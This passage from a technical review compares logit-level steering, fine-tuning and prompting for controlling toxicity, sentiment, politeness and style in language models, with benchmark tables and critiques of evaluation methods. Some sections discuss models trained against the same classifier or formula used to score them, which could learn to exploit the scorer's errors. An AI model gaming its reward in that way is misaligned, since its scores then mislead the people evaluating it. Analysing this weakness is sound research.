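where $W$ is a list of keywords for the attribute, $P$ is the base model's probability and $\tau$ is a threshold. With $\tau$ at 0.01, the strength doubles where the keywords have a total probability of 0.02 and falls to a tenth where they have 0.001. The potato text then continued with crops and reached the military later, through the British navy, where GPT-2 already considered "navy" and "army" likely. A second version replaces the keyword list with a small trained network that predicts whether the next token will be relevant to the attribute.

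Gu and colleagues measured the trade-off as the slope of perplexity against positivity, the probability of positive sentiment according to a classifier. A slope of 82 means that perplexity rises by about 8 points when positivity rises by 10 percentage points. The table shows the effect of the keyword version on four methods. The "best" setting is the one Gu and colleagues judged to balance control and fluency best.

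| Method | Slope, constant strength | Slope, varied strength | Best positivity, constant (%) | Best positivity, varied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 136.7 | 56.8 | 53.1 | 57.5 |
| FUDGE | 72.5 | 17.7 | 52.3 | 58.4 |
| GeDi | 82.2 | 36.5 | 55.2 | 60.5 |
| DExperts | 64.5 | 29.8 | 64.7 | 64.9 |

DExperts, the strongest of the four, gained almost nothing at its best setting. The test used only two prompts, "The food is awful" and "My dog died". FUDGE with varied strength produced one continuation that read "My dog died in a beautiful, easy-going way that my children will cherish", which is fluent and positive but makes little sense. The keyword version would do little after "he grabbed", where the harm depends on ordinary words such as "her".

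#### Varying the strength by uncertainty

Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, adjust the strength without a keyword list. They use entropy, which is zero when a distribution puts all its probability on one token and grows as the probability spreads out. At each step, the method computes the entropy $e$ of the language model's distribution and of the attribute classifier's scores, and raises each to the power

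$$1 + \frac{1}{1+e}$$

with the classifier's power also multiplied by the usual control strength. The power is 2 when the entropy is zero and approaches 1 as it grows. The language model's prediction should therefore count for more where grammar leaves little choice. In the small version of DialoGPT, a model trained on conversations, the average entropy was 3.0 for prepositions and 5.0 for adjectives, which have more room to express an emotion.

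To compare the methods fairly, Shin and colleagues tuned the strength of each until its output was as grammatical as unsteered text, then measured control. On everyday conversations, varying the strength raised small DialoGPT's accuracy for emotions by 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the controller. The gain for Llama 2 7B was only 0.2 points on the same conversations, but 2.7 points on conversations about bookings and travel.

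It is less clear that adapting to uncertainty produced these gains. Before computing the entropy, the method applies a softmax to the probabilities, which makes them almost equal. With 100 candidates and a softmax temperature of 1, the power is about 1.18 whether one token has 99 percent of the probability or all candidates are equally likely. Accuracy also stayed between 82.7 and 83.3 percent for temperatures from 0.1 to 5, although the temperature strongly affects how much the entropy varies. The code may differ from the printed formula, but a constant strength, tuned with equal care, could plausibly work as well.

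### The equivalent settings in fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning and DPO, β sets the strength of control, and a lower β lets the model move further from the original. Ordinary training on selected text has no such parameter, so the strength depends on how clearly the texts show the attribute, how many texts there are and how long training lasts.

Measurements taken during training can be a misleading guide to when to stop. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B with DPO at a range of β values, using 170,000 human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. On held-out pairs, they measured preference accuracy, which is how often the model's implicit reward was higher for the response people had chosen. They also measured the win rate, or how often GPT-5.2 preferred the tuned model's reply to the starting model's. As the KL divergence from the starting model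 grew, preference accuracy kept rising, but the win rate peaked and then fell.

Preference accuracy and win rate can change differently because accuracy is measured on existing replies, whereas win rate is measured on what the model now writes. DPO trains only on a fixed set of pairs. Once the model has moved far enough from the original, its own replies no longer resemble those pairs, and nothing in the training corrects them. With reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own replies, the win rate did not fall over the range that He and colleagues tested. At the same small KL divergence, however, DPO had the higher win rate.

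Training for too long can do more damage than a poor choice of β. The method proposed by He and colleagues adds to DPO a second term that rewards the model's new replies according to its implicit reward. With a weight of 0.03 on this term, the win rate reached 87.8 percent and stayed there. With 0.05 it peaked at 86.9 percent but ended the run at 54.9, and with 0.10 it peaked at 83.1 and ended at 2.2. With plain DPO, it fell only from 84.7 to 84.4 during the run. Saving copies of the model during training and judging text from each would catch such a collapse.

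Preference accuracy stopped rising at about half of the 170,000 pairs, but the win rate kept improving with more data well beyond that. These results concern general helpfulness and harmlessness, so the best stopping point for politeness or reading level could be different.

### Changing the strength after training

An operator can change α for each request, or even for each token, without retraining anything. Changing the sign of α reverses the attribute. Using the same two small models, Liu and colleagues made 94 percent of continuations of neutral prompts positive at an α of 3.2, and only 4 percent at −3.2. Human raters found steering towards negative text more effective than steering towards positive text, perhaps because a positive opening is easier to turn negative than the reverse.

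A fine-tuned model normally has one fixed strength of control. Trying another β requires retraining, which took about 19 GPU-hours per DPO run in He and colleagues' experiment. Control codes avoid retraining if the training data has graded labels. For example, CTRL accepts a review rating such as 1.0 or 5.0 in its prompt.

An operator can also blend the tuned model with the original. For a low-rank adapter, the weights become $W + sBA$, where $s$ is 0 for the original model and 1 for the tuned one. Another way is to run both models and mix their logits, which amounts to steering with the tuned model as expert and the original as anti-expert. Halving the strength doesn't necessarily halve the change in an attribute such as politeness, so each method needs its own sweep of strengths.

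### Several attributes at once

The simplest way to steer towards two attributes is to add both corrections to the logits. Suppose a politeness controller and a positivity controller each have a correction of 1 for "thanks", and each correction is multiplied by a strength of 2. Together they multiply the word's odds by $e^4$, or about 55, while either alone would multiply them by about 7.4. Two strengths that are safe separately can therefore be too strong together. If one controller raises a word's logit and the other lowers it, the corrections offset each other. Testing every combination of strengths also takes much more work as attributes are added, since six strengths for each of three attributes make 216 combinations.

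Shin and colleagues measured the loss of control on the booking conversations with Llama 2 7B. Accuracy was 65.7 percent when they steered for emotion alone and 40.9 percent when they steered for the type of utterance alone, such as a question or a request. When they steered for both, accuracy fell to 59.6 percent for emotion and 23.9 percent for type of utterance. Varying the strength raised these to 65.8 and 28.9 percent, but type of utterance was still well below its accuracy when steered alone.

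Averaging prevents the corrections from piling up. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *C3TG*, a method presented in 2026, fine-tune a separate copy of Llama 2 for each attribute and combine their next-token probabilities:

$$P(v) \propto \prod_i Q_i(v)^{\lambda_i/\Lambda}$$

Here $Q_i$ is the distribution from the model for attribute $i$, $\lambda_i$ is that attribute's weight and $\Lambda$ is the sum of the weights. Because the exponents sum to one, adding an attribute weakens the influence of the others instead of increasing the total strength of control.

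On short everyday stories, C3TG's mixing alone achieved 65.2 percent accuracy, less than fine-tuning a single model (79.0 percent) or prompting (89.5 percent). C3TG reached 90.4 percent only after a second stage, in which classifiers score the story and a language model rewrites it to meet the targets. Most of its lead over fine-tuning therefore comes from rewriting, which isn't logit-level steering. Model Arithmetic, an earlier method that also combines next-token distributions, reached 87.5 percent without rewriting, so this kind of combination can work better than it did in C3TG.

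Conflicting attributes were harder to control. With targets of 1.0 for joy and 0.7 for fear, the average error was 0.27 for Model Arithmetic, 0.19 for prompting and 0.08 for the full C3TG. Model Arithmetic also changed the scores of attributes that should have stayed the same by an average of 0.38, compared with 0.16 for C3TG.

Fine-tuning is also less reliable when the model must control several attributes at once. In *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned Qwen2 7B Instruct on about 10,000 examples per task, written by GPT-4. The model produced the requested sentiment 93.7 percent of the time and the requested topic 93.2 percent, but both together only 75.6 percent. If the two kinds of failure were independent and the prompts equally hard, the joint figure would be about 87 percent.

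Zhu and colleagues raised the score on the combined task to 77.2 percent by training several low-rank adapters and a small network that sets how much each adapter contributes to a given task. Fully fine-tuning the 72B version, a model ten times as large, helped even less, reaching 76.4 percent.

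## Head-to-head results on toxicity and sentiment

Most direct comparisons of steering with fine-tuning reuse the test that Liu and colleagues designed for DExperts in 2021, with GPT-2 Large as the model to control. For toxicity, the model continues each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* 25 times, in at most 20 tokens. Because the prompts are non-toxic, the results measure how well a method prevents accidental toxicity, not how well it works when a user tries to provoke toxic output.

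Perspective gives each continuation a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and researchers summarise the scores in two ways. Average maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For example, suppose one prompt's three continuations score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and another's score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The average maximum toxicity is 0.5, the mean of 0.6 and 0.4. The toxicity probability is 50 percent, although only one of the six continuations scores 0.5 or more. Both measures can also fall when a method makes the 25 continuations more alike, even if their average toxicity stays the same.

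For sentiment, the test has 5,000 neutral prompts, 2,500 positive ones and 2,500 negative ones. A classifier from Hugging Face labels every continuation as either positive or negative. A prompt counts as neutral if 12 or 13 of unsteered GPT-2's 25 continuations are positive, as positive if at least 24 are, and as negative if none are. The hard task is to reverse the sentiment of a positive or negative prompt.

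### The 2021 results

On toxicity, DExperts clearly beat DAPT, the fine-tuning baseline, at almost the same perplexity. PPLM was so slow that Liu and colleagues tested it on only 1,000 of the prompts.

| Method | Kind | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | No control | 0.527 | 52.0 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | Activation editing | 0.520 | 51.8 | 32.6 |
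| Non-toxic expert alone | Fine-tuning | 0.485 | 46.4 | 40.6 |
| DAPT | Fine-tuning | 0.428 | 36.0 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | Steering | 0.363 | 21.7 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, large experts | Steering | 0.314 | 12.8 | 32.4 |
| DExperts, small experts | Steering | 0.302 | 11.8 | 38.2 |

If every continuation from a given model had the same independent chance of being toxic, DExperts with large experts would produce one toxic continuation in about 180, compared with one in 34 for GPT-2 without control.

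Crowdworkers then compared DExperts with GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi on 120 of the prompts. Three people judged each of 960 pairs of continuations. In all four comparisons, they picked DExperts' continuation as the less toxic one more often than the other system's. The margin over GPT-2 was only 10 percentage points, and the two were equally fluent. That margin could hardly have been much larger, because most pairs must have contained no toxic text.

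People noticed the difference in sentiment more easily. When the models had to write negative continuations of positive prompts, raters judged DExperts more successful than GPT-2, PPLM, CTRL and DAPT in 62 to 78 percent of comparisons. GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment, but its text was much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

### The same expert alone and in a pair

DAPT and DExperts differ in training text as well as method, so a closer comparison is between the non-toxic expert used alone and the same expert used in steering. Alone, it had an average maximum toxicity of 0.485 and a perplexity of 40.6. When Liu and colleagues paired it with the anti-expert to steer GPT-2, toxicity was 0.314 and perplexity 32.4, so steering did better on both measures.

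The next table gives the results for reversing sentiment, including those of later methods. For RAD, $k$ is the number of candidate tokens and β is the control strength.

| Method | Kind | Negative prompts continued positively (%) | Positive prompts continued negatively (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | No control | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| PPLM | Activation editing | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| DAPT | Fine-tuning | 14.2 | 12.6 |
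| CTRL | Training with control codes | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| GeDi | Steering | 26.8 | 60.4 |
| One expert alone | Fine-tuning | 43.8 | 38.3 |
| DExperts, large experts | Steering | 36.4 | 64.0 |
| PPO | Fine-tuning | 43.1 | 67.8 |
| Quark | Fine-tuning | 46.6 | 72.5 |
| RELC | Fine-tuning | 59.1 | Not reported |
| RAD, $k$ = 20, β = 30 | Steering | 43.9 | 50.0 |
| RAD, $k$ = 50, β = 60 | Steering | 63.6 | 71.3 |

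On negative prompts, the positive expert produced more positive text alone (43.8 percent) than in the pair (36.4 percent). This may be because DExperts samples only from tokens that are already likely under GPT-2, and few of those are positive after a very negative prompt. The expert alone has no such limit. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the limit also applies after positive prompts, where the pair did far better than the negative expert alone.

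The expert did better than the pair on negative prompts, but its text was also less fluent, with a perplexity of 64.3 compared with 45.8 for the pair. It also drifted towards films, as described earlier. The crowdworkers didn't rate text from the experts alone, so it's unclear whether readers would have preferred the expert's more positive but less relevant continuations.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing logits rather than weights, because only the pair learned from unwanted examples. As described earlier, those examples account for most of the reduction in toxicity. A fairer test would also let the fine-tuned model learn from the toxic comments, for example as rejected responses in preference pairs.

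### Fine-tuning with a scorer

PPO, Quark and RELC come closer to a fair test, because they are trained with scorers that penalise unwanted text. All three beat DExperts on toxicity and on negative prompts in the sentiment test. Average maximum toxicity was 0.218 for PPO, 0.196 for Quark and 0.133 for RELC, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation was 4.4, 3.5 and 0.7 percent, respectively. The weak results of DAPT, a simple kind of fine-tuning, therefore don't extend to fine-tuning in general.

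The advantage also held on a kind of prompt not used in training. In the Quark paper, Lu and colleagues also tested several methods on WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts for short stories. Average maximum toxicity was 0.193 for Quark and 0.234 for PPO, compared with 0.442 for DAPT and 0.343 for DExperts. GeDi did better than DExperts, at 0.261, but its perplexity was 91.

Human ratings support Quark's lead on sentiment more strongly than its lead on toxicity. Lu and colleagues showed raters pairs of continuations, one from Quark and one from another method. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won on the original web prompts. The remaining comparisons apparently had no winner.

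| Quark compared with | Less toxic (%) | More positive, positive target (%) | More negative, negative target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | 12 to 12 | 48 to 12 | 51 to 12 |
| DExperts | 14 to 10 | 32 to 18 | 37 to 29 |
| PPO | 12 to 12 | 16 to 6 | 37 to 21 |

Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every other method, but on these prompts it only tied with DAPT and PPO. DAPT's average maximum toxicity was more than twice Quark's, yet raters who saw one continuation from each found no difference. This can happen because average maximum toxicity measures the worst of 25 texts, while a single random continuation is usually harmless under either method. On the story prompts, raters favoured Quark by 16 to 10 over DAPT and 15 to 8 over PPO.

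### RAD's claim to match retraining

In 2023, Deng and Raffel reported that RAD, which steers with a small reward model, beat other steering methods and matched methods that retrain the language model. Their appendix tables support this for positive sentiment. With 20 candidates and β set to 30, RAD produced positive continuations for 43.9 percent of negative prompts, with a perplexity of 16.7. PPO reached 43.1 percent with a perplexity of 15.2, and Quark reached 46.6 percent with 14.5. RAD's highest result, 63.6 percent, exceeded RELC's, but its perplexity rose to 39.2, compared with 13.8 for RELC.

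RAD compares less well with PPO and Quark at steering positive prompts toward negative sentiment. At the same moderate setting, it continued only 50.0 percent of these prompts negatively, far below both. With 50 candidates and β at 60, it reached 71.3 percent, about the same as Quark, but the text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 40.1 compared with Quark's 14.7.

RAD had lower toxicity scores than Quark at several settings. With 20 candidates and β = 100, its average maximum toxicity was 0.148 and its perplexity 13.7, compared with Quark's 0.196 and 12.5. At β = 300, RAD's toxicity fell to 0.099, the lowest of any method in the comparison, but perplexity rose to 20.0 and distinct-2 fell from 0.81 to 0.76. RAD was scored with a later version of Perspective, which rates the same text as less toxic, so these figures may overstate its advantage over Quark.

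### Perplexity scores that don't belong together

In the later papers, fine-tuned models appear far more fluent than steered ones. In Cao and colleagues' sentiment results, perplexity is 13.8 for RELC, 25.8 for DExperts and 11.3 for unsteered GPT-2. Liu and colleagues had measured higher perplexities for both DExperts (45.8) and GPT-2 (29.3).

The discrepancies go back to Lu and colleagues' paper, which cites Liu and colleagues as the source of every baseline result except PPO's. Its figure of 25.83 for DExperts is probably a copying error, since the original is 45.83. The difference in GPT-2's perplexity is more serious. Liu and colleagues reported 25.5 in the toxicity test and 29.3 in the sentiment test, but Lu and colleagues' paper lists 11.3 and 11.4. The figures for GeDi, DAPT and PPLM are the same in both papers. Both papers used GPT-2 XL to measure perplexity and nucleus sampling with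 a threshold of 0.9, so neither setting explains the difference.

A rough correction is to divide each method's perplexity by GPT-2's perplexity from the same set of measurements. For toxicity, the ratios are 1.27 for DExperts, 1.26 for PPO, 1.23 for DAPT, 1.10 for Quark and 1.04 for RELC. DExperts and PPO would then be about equally fluent, and Quark and RELC would have a modest lead. For positive sentiment, the ratios are 1.57 for DExperts, 1.33 for PPO, 1.27 for Quark and 1.22 for RELC, so fine-tuning keeps a clearer advantage.

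This correction may favour steering too much. On the story prompts, Lu and colleagues list perplexities of 13.0 for GPT-2, 14.5 for Quark, 38.1 for DAPT and 42.5 for DExperts. They added these prompts to the test themselves, so they can't have copied the baselines from the 2021 results. But it would be odd for further training on ordinary web pages to triple GPT-2's perplexity, so they may still have generated or scored the text in two different ways.

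Human ratings suggest that Quark is more fluent than DExperts, but by less than the published perplexities imply. Raters found Quark more fluent in 26 percent of comparisons on the web prompts and less fluent in 21 percent. On the story prompts, they found it more fluent in 38 percent and less fluent in 21 percent.

RAD's perplexity also depends on how many candidates it samples from. In the toxicity test, with the control strength β at 10, raising the number of candidates from 20 to 50 increased perplexity from 12.5 to 16.9. Raising β from 10 to 100 with 20 candidates increased it less, from 12.5 to 13.7. GPT-2, PPO and Quark used nucleus sampling, so a small difference in perplexity between them and RAD is weak evidence of how much steering affects fluency.

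### Training on the test's own classifier

PPO and Quark had a further advantage in the sentiment test because Lu and colleagues used the same Hugging Face classifier to reward them during training and to judge their final output. Suppose the classifier reacts too strongly to "wonderful" and labels "The wonderful soup made everyone ill" as positive. A model trained against it can learn to insert "wonderful" and score well on the test without writing more positive text. The human ratings show that Quark's text was more positive than that of DExperts, but they don't show how much of the difference in the automatic scores came from exploiting the classifier's errors.

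RELC's result is stronger evidence in this respect because its reward came from a different classifier than the one used for evaluation. The reward classifier was trained on IMDB film reviews. The training prompts were the openings of those reviews, while the test prompts came from general web pages. RELC still produced a higher share of positive text than PPO or Quark. However, both classifiers were trained on film reviews, so they may share some errors, and Cao and colleagues collected human ratings for summarisation but not for sentiment.

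The steering methods also overlap with the evaluator, though less directly. DExperts' experts and RAD's reward model trained on versions of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the film reviews that the evaluator had learned from. They could learn the same associations as the evaluator, but they never received its scores.

For toxicity, PPO, Quark and RELC all used Perspective both for the training reward and to evaluate the results. Liu and colleagues, and Deng and Raffel, instead trained their controllers on Jigsaw's human labels. DAPT's training documents were also chosen using Perspective, but its training did not use scores of its own output. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases. They included human ratings as a check, and in those ratings their method had only a small advantage over DExperts on the web prompts.

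A clean comparison would train with one classifier and test with another that was trained on different data. People would also rate a sample with enough toxic continuations to reveal any difference between the methods.

### A toxicity scorer that changes

Jigsaw has updated Perspective repeatedly, often without an announcement. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023, they rescored the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, which Perspective had first scored before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The score of "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Another 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic, many of them with slurs that the older version had missed.

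Results for detoxification methods also changed. UDDIA, which adjusts GPT-2 during generation, had a published average maximum toxicity of 0.332. Months later, the same continuations scored 0.236. Comparing the new score with older methods' published scores would have shown an improvement that came entirely from the change in the scorer.

Deng and Raffel knew of this problem and rescored most of the older methods' output in May and June 2023. The table shows how much the results changed.

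| Method | Average maximum toxicity, as first published | Average maximum toxicity, 2023 scorer | Toxicity probability, 2023 scorer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.384 | 25.7 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.376 | 24.0 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.270 | 9.3 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.242 | 5.5 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.201 | 2.1 |
| PPO | 0.218 | Not rescored | Not rescored |
| Quark | 0.196 | Not rescored | Not rescored |
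| RAD, $k$ = 20, β = 50 | – | 0.183 | 1.4 |
| RAD, $k$ = 20, β = 100 | – | 0.148 | 0.5 |

The 2021 methods kept the same order after rescoring, which makes DExperts' lead over GeDi and DAPT more credible, but the gaps between them changed. DAPT's average maximum toxicity was 0.065 above GeDi's in the original results and 0.028 above it after rescoring. Pozzobon and colleagues also found that rescoring made DAPT look less toxic relative to the other methods.

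Deng and Raffel kept the published scores for PPO and Quark because both models had been trained against the older version of Perspective, and training against the new version would have produced different models. In their table, Quark's score of 0.196 looks almost equal to DExperts' 0.201, but the first comes from the old version and the second from the new one, so they are not directly comparable.

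The rescored figures for the other methods are 63 to 73 percent of the published ones. If the scores for Quark and PPO had fallen by a similar proportion, Quark's would be 0.12 to 0.14 and PPO's would be 0.14 to 0.16. RAD scored 0.148 with β at 100 and 0.114 with β at 200. On this estimate, RAD matches fine-tuning on toxicity, as Deng and Raffel concluded, but its lead over Quark disappears. The estimate is uncertain, partly because Lu and colleagues scored their text in early 2022, when Perspective may already have changed. Quark's text might also score worse on a scorer that Quark hadn't trained against.

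RELC's published lead has the same weakness. Cao and colleagues compare RELC's score of 0.133 with GPT-2's 2021 score, which implies a 75 percent reduction. Against GPT-2's 2023 score, the reduction would be 65 percent, close to RAD's 61 percent with β at 100.

Researchers will soon be unable to resolve such questions with Perspective, because the service closes after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A new method's scores will then not be comparable with published ones unless researchers run another classifier on saved text from both the new and earlier methods. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' continuations with the date of scoring. Deng and Raffel could rescore DExperts and GeDi only because such text was available.

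### Newer models

Few comparisons on newer models include both approaches, and their results conflict on which is better. Steering and fine-tuning have each reduced toxicity in Meta's Llama models, but mostly in separate experiments. Deng and Raffel steered the first Llama models with the same small reward model they had used for GPT-2. With β at 100, average maximum toxicity fell by about a third, from 0.338 to 0.221 for the 7B model and from 0.337 to 0.232 for the 65B model. At the same β, it fell by 61 percent for GPT-2.

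Increasing β to 500 lowered toxicity to 0.125–0.133 for all four sizes of Llama, but perplexity rose from 10–13 to almost 30. Deng and Raffel suspect that the effect was weaker because the reward model, a copy of GPT-2 Small, splits text into different tokens from Llama. They recommend using a reward model from the same family as the base model. The size of the base model made little difference.

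Cao and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on Llama 2 7B. Prompting with detoxification instructions gave an average maximum toxicity of 0.409 with one example and 0.426 with three. Fine-tuning with PPO gave 0.276, and with RELC 0.176. They ran both fine-tuning methods themselves, so RELC's advantage over PPO doesn't depend on copied scores here. They didn't test steering. RELC's 0.176 can't be compared with RAD's 0.221 because the base models were different, and probably the versions of Perspective were too.

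Meng and colleagues tested both approaches on the original Llama 7B. They found that 12.3 percent of continuations were toxic after reinforcement learning and 14.4 percent with steering. This matches the ranking of PPO and DExperts on GPT-2, but the difference is small.

Weng and colleagues, by contrast, report that their steering method, TRACE, reduced toxicity more than reinforcement learning and other training methods did on both GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2B. But they took at least some of their scores for older methods from earlier papers.

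*CausalDetox* (2026) combines fine-tuning with steering. It steers by editing the activations of selected attention heads, the parts of the network that combine information from different positions in the text, rather than by changing logits. On prompts from ToxiGen, it reports a toxicity score of 0.250 for Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning 18 of the heads lowered the score to 0.220, and steering the fine-tuned model lowered it to 0.169, with hardly any increase in perplexity. The paper concludes that fine-tuning captured most of the possible improvement, but by its own figures steering contributed 63 percent of the total reduction. The comparison doesn't include steering without fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the model needed both.

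GPT-2 also remains in use as a test model. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026), which steers individual neurons, still measures detoxification on GPT-2 because published results for other methods are available for that model. This makes it easy to compare a new method with earlier ones, but the new comparisons then reuse old perplexity and toxicity scores.

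## Choosing for instruction-tuned models: prompting, access and cost

Most of the comparisons so far used base models. With an instruction-tuned model, a user can ask for polite, positive or easy text in the prompt. This needs no labelled data or training and adds little computation to generation, so steering or fine-tuning is worth the effort only if it works better than prompting.

### How well a plain request works

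In 2024, Ashok and Póczos compared prompting with steering in ConGenBench, a collection of controlled-writing tasks. The request was a single line, such as "Make the output nontoxic", and they did not try to improve its wording. Three crowdworkers rated each output from 1 to 10, usually for 50 prompts per task. The table gives the average ratings of how well Mistral Instruct 7B's output showed each attribute. NeuroLogic, a steering method, writes out the most likely ending after each candidate token and scores the result.

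| Method | Non-toxic | Positive | World news | Sensational | Exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | – | 6.79 | 7.08 | 6.76 |
| Plain request | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 |
| Request with two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.04 | 7.55 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 6.93 | 7.03 |
| Written by a person | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 |

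The plain request beat both steering methods on all five attributes, although its lead over FUDGE on sensationalism was only 0.02 points. Its 0.51-point lead over FUDGE on non-toxicity isn't much larger than the average standard deviation of 0.43, so its consistent lead across attributes is stronger evidence than any single gap. The request also didn't reduce fluency. The last row is only a rough guide to human ability, because the study's first author wrote all the texts.

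Some of the highly rated outputs may not have continued the prompt. Asked for a positive continuation of "A lot of drivers put a", one instruction-tuned model replied "Sure, I'd be happy to help." FUDGE continued the sentence by describing drivers who put effort into their car's appearance. An obscene prompt drew an apology, which is non-toxic but does not continue the prompt.

Ashok and Póczos may also have chosen poor strengths for the steering methods, because they chose them by reading five outputs per setting on the sentiment task. They never combined a request with steering, although a practitioner could do both.

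Ashok and Póczos report almost nothing about fine-tuning for a single attribute. They tried prefix tuning on sentiment, found it resource-intensive and disappointing, and dropped it without publishing scores. They found that prompting outperformed several steering methods, but their results leave open whether a model fine-tuned for politeness would beat one that is asked to be polite.

Requests worked much less well for requirements that involve counting. On the toxicity prompts, Mistral Instruct wrote exactly five words 12 percent of the time when asked to, and never used exactly two verbs. NeuroLogic wrote exactly five words only 3 percent of the time and also never used exactly two verbs, but it always produced exactly two sentences, which Mistral Instruct did 92 percent of the time when asked. A program can check such requirements, so an operator could generate outputs until one passes.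 This takes about eight attempts on average at a 12 percent success rate, but repeated attempts are unlikely to help where the model never succeeds.

Irony was also harder. The plain request scored 7.65 and the human writer 7.91. Ashok and Póczos have no ratings for steering on this task because FUDGE took 14 hours to generate five stories and NeuroLogic hadn't finished one after 24 hours.

### When the model does not follow requests

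The results for SWAI, which steers with a table of token scores, appear to contradict those of ConGenBench. In An and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, SWAI produced the intended reading level 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.1 percent for prompting. For politeness, the figures were 77.2 and 56.7 percent.

These were base models, however, and they seem to have largely ignored the prompt. An and colleagues found that prompting hardly changed how often the output used words typical of each class. SWAI therefore beat prompting where prompting had little effect, whereas the models in ConGenBench had learned to follow requests. The two studies are compatible, and neither shows how SWAI would compare with prompting on an instruction-tuned Llama.

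SWAI's lead over other steering methods is also less certain than the reading-level results suggest, because DExperts probably wasn't working as intended there. On politeness, where DExperts did work, it reached 68.8 percent accuracy with a perplexity of 15.6. SWAI was more accurate, but its perplexity was 25.9, compared with 18.6 for prompting. On the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, SWAI's perplexity on politeness was lower than prompting's (31.9 compared with 38.8), so the loss of fluency wasn't consistent. An and colleagues didn't test a fine-tuned model.

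### Changing one attribute without changing others

A model can follow a request and still change something the user wanted to keep. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues measured this in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2026), where instruction-tuned models rewrote news articles, social media posts, passages from novels and film or television synopses. They used formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A text is therefore a point in a four-dimensional space, and a request is for a move to another point.

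If $g_0$ is the position of the source text, $g^*$ the requested position and $\hat g$ the position of the rewritten text, the three measures are

$$\text{error}=\|g^*-\hat g\|,\qquad \text{miscalibration}=\frac{\|(g^*-\hat g)_{\parallel}\|}{\|g^*-g_0\|},\qquad \text{side effects}=\frac{\|(g^*-\hat g)_{\perp}\|}{\|\hat g-g_0\|}$$

The symbol ∥ marks the part of the error along the requested direction, and ⊥ marks the part at right angles to it. Suppose a text has reading difficulty 0.3 and formality 0.4, and the user asks to raise the difficulty to 0.6. The model returns a text with difficulty 0.5 and formality 0.6. The error is 0.22. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, because difficulty rose too little. The side-effect score is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71, because formality rose although the user didn't ask for it.

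Real models did about as badly as this example on side effects. Llama 3.3 70B had the best median score in the Llama 3 family, at 0.72. Its errors were larger when a request went against the usual association between attributes. The median error was 0.54 when the user wanted a text to become harder but less formal, or easier but more formal, compared with 0.40 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in the same direction.

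Better prompts mainly brought the size of the change closer to what was requested. When Chang and colleagues added detailed instructions to the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B and removed a sentence telling it to change nothing else, median miscalibration fell from 0.67 to 0.44, but side effects remained severe.

Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the smallest error worked better. With four rewrites, Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, slightly below the 0.429 that GPT-4.1 achieved with one. But doubling the number of rewrites lowered the error by at most 0.031, so further gains soon required many more rewrites.

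Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, using the error as a penalty. This test covered only reading difficulty and formality, and the table gives means, so the figures can't be compared with the medians above.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 rewrites | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
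| Fine-tuned to reduce the error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Fine-tuning reduced the error by 60 percent, but side effects rose slightly. The original model's low side-effect score is partly misleading, because the model returned the source text unchanged for 13 percent of the prompts, and unchanged text has no side effects. The fine-tuned model no longer returned text unchanged.

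Before fine-tuning, the side-effect score was worse for requests that went against the usual association between difficulty and formality (0.330) than for requests that followed it (0.216). After fine-tuning, the scores were almost the same, at 0.317 and 0.322. Chang and colleagues interpret this as better independent control of the two attributes, but the gap closed mostly because side effects got worse for the requests that followed the association.

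This is the study of instruction-tuned models most relevant to choosing between prompting and fine-tuning for style. It used the same formulas for the training reward and the test score, which is a weakness. The difficulty formula depends on word and sentence length, so the model could have learned to satisfy it without making the text suitably hard for a reader.

Chang and colleagues didn't test logit-level steering, but a controller can learn the same associations from its labelled data. An and colleagues' advanced articles average about 1,000 tokens and their elementary ones about 650, so a controller trained on whole articles could learn length along with reading level.

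### What a study of truthfulness adds

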